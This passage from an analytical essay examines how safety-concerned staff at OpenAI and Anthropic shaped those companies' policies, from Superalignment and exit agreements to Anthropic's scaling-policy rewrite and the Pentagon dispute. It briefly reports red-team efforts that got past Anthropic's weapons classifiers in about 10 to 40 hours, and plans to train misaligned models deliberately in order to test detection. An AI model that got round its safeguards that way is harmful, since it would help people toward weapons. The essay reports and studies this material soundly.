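Four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and OpenAI's head of alignment, Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) set the goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. Developers trained models partly by having people judge their answers, a method that would stop working once models did things people could not evaluate.

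The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. First, the team had to find ways for AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. It also planned to search models automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in their internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them. This work required training and running large models, so the team's prospects depended on its access to chips.

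OpenAI's pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" was looser than it sounded. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if its total then grew tenfold, the pledge would come to only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to the problem, not strictly to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute. It gave no timetable for spreading the computing power over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last.

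On any of these readings, the team had reason to expect more than it received. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn it never got close to 20%. It had an ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between reviews, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The team still produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

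Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a team that has just lost its budget are unlikely to be neutral. But Leike described the shortage under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. It could have argued that less than a quarter of the four years had passed and that it might have delivered most of the computing power later, but that defence would have been stronger if it had kept the team.

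Five of the sources said the chip shortage worsened after the board crisis, and another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, although he did not formally leave for another six months. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. The team had no budget guaranteed to continue without him, so when he lost his standing by voting against Altman, his colleagues lost much of their bargaining power too.

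### The departures of 2024

In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and later testified that he had a big new idea that suited a new company better. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also told the colleagues he was leaving behind that he was counting on them to change the company's culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In Hirschman's terms, Leike combined exit with voice, while Sutskever simply left. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

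OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and set out a different approach, which put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about how to control future ones. This approach did not require a separate team with a claim on a fifth of the company's chips. It is a respectable position, since researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn about superintelligence before it exists.

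Goldman reported Kokotajlo's estimate that, by August 2024, nearly half of the staff focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, with about 16 of roughly 30 remaining. The estimate is plausible, since Goldman named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including the cofounder John Schulman. But Kokotajlo had left in April, and he had to decide which of his former colleagues counted as working on AGI safety. His figure of 16 remaining staff is close to McAleese's count of 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI a year later. Neither figure includes most of the people who stop current models from producing malware or abuse.

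OpenAI did not dispute the numbers in its reply, which Goldman added a day after publication. A spokesperson defended the company's record on capability and safety, expressed confidence in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Some of the staff who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI had also set up a safety and security committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board in August. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought AGI was decades away and its dangers overhyped, so they would have seen little cause for alarm in the departures.

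Kokotajlo said that the exits were not coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman. He couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, but he described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what those people could publish. Hirschman thought that uncoordinated exits like these weaken voice. By contrast, the threat that brought Altman back worked because 747 people made it at once.

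The decline continued after Kokotajlo's estimate. Later in 2024 OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, and about half of its members left the company. Campbell said she had looked for another post at OpenAI but couldn't find one that let her do the work she wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", as Scripps News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

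### The exit agreements and the right to warn

According to Kahn, departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. If they broke it, or even acknowledged that the clause existed, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. Employees had also heard that they would forfeit their shares if they refused to sign. Ex-employees who kept quiet before May 2024 may therefore have been content, or they may have been protecting their shares. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity partly because they feared losing theirs.

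Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement when he left, and said he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms. Altman responded that he had not known about the provision for cancelling shares and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was already correcting its paperwork. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel shares, which made it harder to accept that he had not known. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their shares whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to disparage it.

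Less than two weeks later, 13 people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, among them Kokotajlo, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

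The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments. The first was not to enforce agreements that stopped people from criticising the companies over risk, or punish critics by withholding money they had earned. The second was to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third was to support a culture of open criticism, and the fourth was not to retaliate against anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

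OpenAI had largely granted the first request before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused that change. It came about because people refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreements or spoke to reporters, and because of the publicity that followed. The letter was an attempt to turn that change, which OpenAI had made out of embarrassment, into a rule for the whole industry. Its last request was much harder for companies to accept, because it would let individual employees decide when the public interest outweighed a company's secrets.

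### What staff won and what they did not

The directors who dismissed Altman wanted a chief executive whose word they could trust, and they had the legal power to appoint one. Altman got his job back, and the directors might have kept their seats if they had not dismissed him, though their position was already insecure. In October 2023, after Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, Sutskever and Altman had discussed removing her from the board, and Sutskever had at one point supported the idea. The dismissal led to an outside investigation and kept Altman off the board for about four months, but it did not give safety-concerned people any lasting control. Campbell thought the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

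The Superalignment team had only a public promise and Sutskever's standing to secure the computing power it wanted. The team's existence was still an achievement for staff. Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement themselves, and a company without people like them would have been less likely to set a four-year deadline for controlling superintelligence. But OpenAI would have had commercial uses for the same chips whoever worked there. When those uses conflicted with the team's needs, the team could not enforce the promise and could at most embarrass the company after Sutskever and Leike had left.

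Staff had their clearest success over the exit agreements. They wanted to be able to speak, and they relied on a costly refusal to sign and on help from journalists. Altman said the company was already revising its paperwork, so future leavers might have got better terms anyway, but OpenAI is much less likely to have released past employees so quickly without the publicity. By its own account the company had never used the clause, so in dropping it OpenAI gave up only control over what former staff said.

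Kokotajlo used that freedom in August 2024, when he and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. They said OpenAI's objections to the bill did "not seem in good faith". Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition in some sense betrayed the plan he and others had in 2022, when they hoped voluntary safety commitments would become a template for law. California's governor vetoed the bill the following month.

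## Anthropic: a lab founded and led by safety-concerned people

At OpenAI, safety-concerned staff faced a chief executive with other priorities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his cofounders are safety-concerned, and they have hired many people who share their fears. If employing such people changes what a lab does, the effect should be clearest at Anthropic. But the staff's contribution is harder to identify there, because the leaders might have done the same things without them.

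Nobody has published a full count of Anthropic's safety-concerned employees, but Beth Barnes, who runs the testing nonprofit METR, gave a partial one in the comments under Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). From memory, she named 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on technical safety elsewhere, 21 of them for years at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. She thought there were probably about 30 more whose cases were less clear. McAleese's estimate of 40 technical safety staff looks low by comparison, although some of the people Barnes named, such as the cofounder Jared Kaplan, have jobs that cover more than technical safety.

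### A safety company at the frontier

Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, including some who had built GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time. The founders' plan depended on keeping pace with rivals, although according to Martin Cid Magazine the company built its identity on slowing down where rivals sped up. The founders expected other companies to build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic did. They thought that having their own frontier models would let them study the dangers firsthand, and that competitors and governments would take more notice of safety rules that a successful company already followed.

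Anthropic hopes for what it calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. There is some evidence that this happened. In its account of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

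The idea for Anthropic's safety policy came from outside the company, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, developed it with METR in 2023 and pitched it to AI companies. In the first version, Anthropic credits METR, then called ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board. The British government was also pressing the labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might therefore have adopted something similar without Anthropic's example, though probably later.

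The main objection to the founders' theory is that acting on it added a strong competitor to the race. A lab that wants to influence others from the frontier must keep training more powerful models, and each one gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Karnofsky himself wrote that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's existence gives OpenAI less room to slow down.

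Anthropic's defenders can answer that its founders would otherwise have been building models somewhere else. Karnofsky also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, he was offering to give something up, which the head of a small research institute could not have done. Whether being able to make that offer was worth the extra competition depends on how rivals respond and on whether Anthropic keeps its promises when doing so hurts its business.

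### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its most demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 2, was at ASL-2, which meant it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet reliable enough to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

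The company promised to test its models every time the effective computing power behind them grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements after training. It designed the tests to give a warning with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power. If a model triggered the warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it. If the model had already passed into the next level, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and executives would consider deleting them.

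In its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Anthropic was a little less direct in the accompanying announcement, where it wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in such a case.

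Anthropic's board of directors could amend the 2023 policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company had set up to choose some of its directors. Anthropic also said it could envisage loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition from another American company would not have qualified. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous.

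### How the promise changed

Over the next two years, Anthropic kept the promise to pause but loosened many of the rules around it. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that staff show a model was well short of each danger threshold. It dropped the sixfold margin, saying the science of testing was too immature to support an exact figure, and extended the testing interval from three months to six. Signs that a model could copy itself would now lead to more tests instead of automatic safeguards. But the company also strengthened the policy in one respect by adding a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

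In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring them to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, saying for instance that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people misusing a model, not from a few employees taking it. But each change relaxed a requirement shortly before Anthropic would have had to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the central promise, stated on its first page, not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

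Anthropic removed that commitment in the complete rewrite it published on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts the strictest safeguards in the second group. It still promises to delay its models in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads everyone else. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can show strong evidence that the model is safe, until Anthropic matches them. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, the reason Anthropic gave for the rewrite.

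The July revision of Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lets the company justify going ahead with a risky model partly on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous anyway. If that argument is a major part of a decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the decision, and the company must publish its reasoning. These requirements are a real procedural check, but allowing the argument reverses the principle in the 2023 footnote.

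In place of the pause, Anthropic committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, against which it would grade its own progress, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promised outside review of these reports once its models reached a very high level of capability. In April 2026 it clarified that it might still pause in other circumstances, but did not commit to doing so.

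### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that the most capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

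Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he was not a typical employee, but he wrote that his views were his own. He argued that the old rules made honest assessment harder. If staff had concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to stop or drastically slow its work. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to decide that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he expected the pressure to grow because its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years.

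He also doubted that a pause would do any good. He thought that as long as the evidence remained ambiguous, outsiders would see a company that stopped alone as raising a false alarm, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He did not rule out that Anthropic should one day pause alone, but he did not trust anyone to specify the right circumstances in advance.

The pressure that Karnofsky described is evidence that the old promise had some force, because nobody would have agonised over a rule they expected to ignore. Removing the penalty probably makes it easier for staff to report a danger honestly, but it also makes it easier for the company to carry on after they have reported it. The effect of the change therefore depends largely on whether publicity alone can stop a lab that has admitted its model is dangerous. Karnofsky conceded that the power of the new commitments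 was "very much an open question", and said that people had discussed it a good deal, particularly inside Anthropic.

### Whether staff had oversold the policy

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic employees had told him about the old one. He wrote that they had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. When he worried that Anthropic was speeding up AI progress, they had told him to judge the company by the policy's thresholds. He also said he had warned them that no company could protect its models from state hackers while working at full speed, and that almost all of them had dismissed the warning.

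Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead, had publicly defended the policy. He replied that Habryka was quoting him unfairly. He said he had been answering a claim that the policy did not specify when Anthropic would pause, which it plainly did, and had not promised that the company would never change it. He added that he had always thought such policies would work mainly by becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

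Karnofsky called the pause commitments "implied" and wrote that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise them if other developers did not follow suit. The 2023 text fits Habryka's reading better, since Anthropic wrote "we commit" and described an exception much too narrow to cover ordinary competition. Outside specialists had also understood it that way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Habryka exempted Karnofsky from his complaint because he had found Karnofsky's statements consistent over the years.

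The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the policy change as a matter of trust and noted that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments he was now unwinding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post. Some people joined Anthropic, or declined to campaign against it, partly because they believed it would stop if it had to. If safety-concerned employees passed on that assurance in good faith, they made the company more credible, but it later needed flexibility more than that credibility.

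### Evidence of restraint

Anthropic has sometimes delayed or limited the release of its models. Its leaders say it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and kept it private partly to avoid setting off a race. The delay may have lost it the lead in the consumer market. This is good evidence of what the founders believed, because no policy required the delay and they dominated what was then a small company, but it is little evidence about later employees. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. Limiting the release also protected Anthropic from blame for any wave of break-ins.

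Its use of ASL-3 safeguards is better documented. Anthropic switched them on in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its new model was safe, though it had no proof that the model was dangerous. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what Claude answers and block help with biological and chemical weapons. The classifiers cost money to run and annoy customers when they block harmless questions.

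Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the Responsible Scaling Policy, mostly because the work needed the cooperation of many people. Engineers had to build the classifiers into every product, commercial staff had to deal with complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners who resold Claude had to run the same checks. Many of these people were busy, and some had their own views about what was dangerous. A published goal backed by leadership gave safeguards staff something to cite when a colleague wanted to cut corners.

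The result is less impressive if the safeguards are easy to get round. Habryka believed that roughly ten hours' effort was enough to defeat any model's defences. His example involved sarin, a chemical weapon outside the scope of the strongest safeguards. A researcher who worked on that attack replied that a later method that worked for biology had taken about 40 hours, and that Anthropic had since fixed the flaw. Anthropic also described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. The episode therefore shows that safety-concerned people can get a lab to do something moderately expensive that it would otherwise have done badly, but it isn't evidence that they could get a lab to stop training.

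Anthropic opened its Risk Reports to criticism by having them reviewed before its policy required it to. In the first report, in February 2026, it argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) covered these in an updated review.

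### METR's staff inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company. They received company equipment and desks and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's own staff do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive details. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for decisions that rested on information it could not publish. It linked the arrangement to a pledge Amodei had made in September and to a White House accord in which several AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators.

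On 5 November, METR published its first assessment under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one, and readers cannot tell which mattered more.

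Even so, METR's access let outsiders learn something Anthropic had not told them. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

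The 1.97 figure matters because Anthropic's stricter rules, including compulsory outside review of heavily redacted reports, would apply if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. The threshold is based on how fast models improve, not how fast researchers work, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic had nearly reached it. But a company that decides for itself how to describe such a figure has an obvious interest in choosing the lower description.

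Critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could end its access at will. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The arrangement gives outsiders information but no authority, so Anthropic's leaders still decide whether to act on what METR finds.

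### Who holds power

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal structure lets directors put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to investors, but it seldom requires them to.

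*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a body of five trustees who hold a special class of shares in Anthropic. The shares let them elect one of the company's five directors at first and eventually three, a majority. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. They manage the Trust for a purpose rather than for particular beneficiaries, and they choose their own successors. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

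Anthropic's founders also secured control of most shareholder votes before the company sold shares to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported in September 2026 that they would otherwise have had little say beside outside investors. According to Fortune's account of the share-offering documents Anthropic filed on 26 October, a single share held by a holding company belonging to the seven cofounders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the Trust's choice of directors. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the holding company includes fewer than three of them for 90 days.

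Public shareholders will therefore find it very hard to force Anthropic to put profit first. This removes one common explanation for why companies abandon their principles, but it also leaves very few people who can correct the founders if they are wrong. The Trust could in theory correct them, because it elects most of the directors and directors can replace a chief executive. OpenAI's directors used this power in 2023 but could not uphold their decision once the staff rebelled. Anthropic's trustees might also need the employees' support.

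### What employees can do

Under the July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Employees have no vote on these decisions or on changes to the policy. The first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both cofounders.

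Staff have a right to information and some protection if they complain. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the possible recipients must be a director. Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. In 2024, soon after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had used such terms in some severance agreements and said it was removing them.

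Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy gave all staff with ordinary clearance the full Risk Reports. The company now has to show the full version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. It had about 5,300 staff by the end of September, so the guarantee of full access covers fewer than 4% of them. Anthropic said it needed to protect very sensitive information as it grew, which is reasonable for a company worried about espionage. But employees who can't see all the evidence will find it harder to challenge a report's conclusions.

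These channels are designed for cases where the company breaks its own rules. An employee who thinks a rule is too weak, or that the board was wrong to abandon one, can only try to persuade the leadership or resign. There is some room for persuasion, because staff comments on a draft Risk Report go to the chief executive, the board and the Trust along with the report. Amodei would also find it awkward to lose many safety researchers, given how much the company's reputation depends on them. In early 2026 the company's leaders resisted outside pressure in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, but they and the staff largely agreed on the issue.

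Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned. He was first author on its paper about the classifiers that Karnofsky later presented as the policy's main success. In a letter to colleagues that he posted online on 9 February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, the company and society. He said that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He also warned that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises happening at once. He planned to return to Britain and was considering studying poetry.

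Sharma did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule or name a decision he opposed. He did not mention the rewritten policy that Anthropic published 15 days later, and nothing public shows that it was why he left. He praised his colleagues and was proud of their work together. His letter is still useful evidence because he had succeeded at Anthropic by most standards and had no obvious grievance. He felt the pressure at a company whose leaders shared his concerns, so it cannot all have come from leaders who didn't care.

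### Founders' influence and employees' influence

For the most part, Anthropic's founders and its safety-concerned employees have both wanted to build powerful AI more carefully than anyone else. The founders can pursue this goal by running the company, and they now control half the vote. Employees can use their expertise, exercise their right to complain, or leave.

Without these founders, there would probably have been no Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, no Trust, and no group of six METR employees in the building. With the same founders and a less committed staff, Anthropic would probably still have announced all three, but it would have lacked people to make the policy work from day to day. If Karnofsky is right, the classifiers would have been much weaker without the months that staff spent pressing other departments to install them properly. Employees' influence is most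 visible in this work, and it was greatest when they were carrying out a rule that the leaders had already approved.

The abandoned commitment to pause is a better test, because some employees' expectations conflicted with the company's commercial interests. Those who had told Habryka that the policy was binding either changed their minds or lost the argument, and no protest like the OpenAI staff's 2023 letter became public. Many may have been persuaded, since Karnofsky argued for the change on grounds of safety rather than profit, though they also held shares in a company that a pause would have hurt. Of the employees, Karnofsky most clearly changed Anthropic's conduct. He was worried about catastrophic risk, and he spent a year inside the company successfully arguing that it should drop its promise to pause.

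## Staff opposition to military uses of AI at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US defence department pressed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to let it use their AI models for any legal purpose. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to insist that the models not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused to give up those limits, while OpenAI and Google signed contracts. All three companies dealt with the same customer within about two months, so their staff's influence is easier to compare.

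### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Google employees had already protested successfully against one military contract. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A few days later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but said Google would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

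Staff had leverage in 2018 because the Pentagon's projects needed new engineering. To win more sensitive contracts, Google needed an "air gap", which isolates computers from other networks. Nine engineers refused to build it, and managers postponed it. But the protest didn't stop Maven, because other companies took over the work. The data-analysis firm Palantir now supplies Maven's main system.

Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. It did not need anyone's permission, because the pledge was only company policy. At the time, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on national security. Creative Collaboration's *580+ Google employees including DeepMind researchers urge Pichai to refuse*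 (2026) notes that Google had already returned to defence work by then, winning a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

Google had also made another protest harder to organise. One person told Fortune (2026) that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. In 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

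### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's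 AI contracts.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision. Its objection was narrow, and its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies. He also pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks.

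The department said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from decisions about targets. Fortune (2026) suggested on the day of the final deadline that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous". Anthropic complained that legal language in the latest draft would let the department ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

The department also objected to a supplier having any say in the matter, and Hegseth told Anthropic that no company would have a veto over the department. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the department phone it to request exceptions as the need arose, an arrangement that would be hard to accept during an operation. Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits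 of its own product, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory because they treated Anthropic as a danger but Claude as essential. On 26 February he announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

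The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the penalties combined could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

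### How the courts have ruled

Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the penalties in March and ruled against the government in August. She found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, which had declared Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. In the email, Michael wrote that they were "very close" to a deal.

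On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Lin had found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model after delivery, but by then the government had shifted to arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it, which is harder to rule out.

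The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

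### "We Will Not Be Divided"

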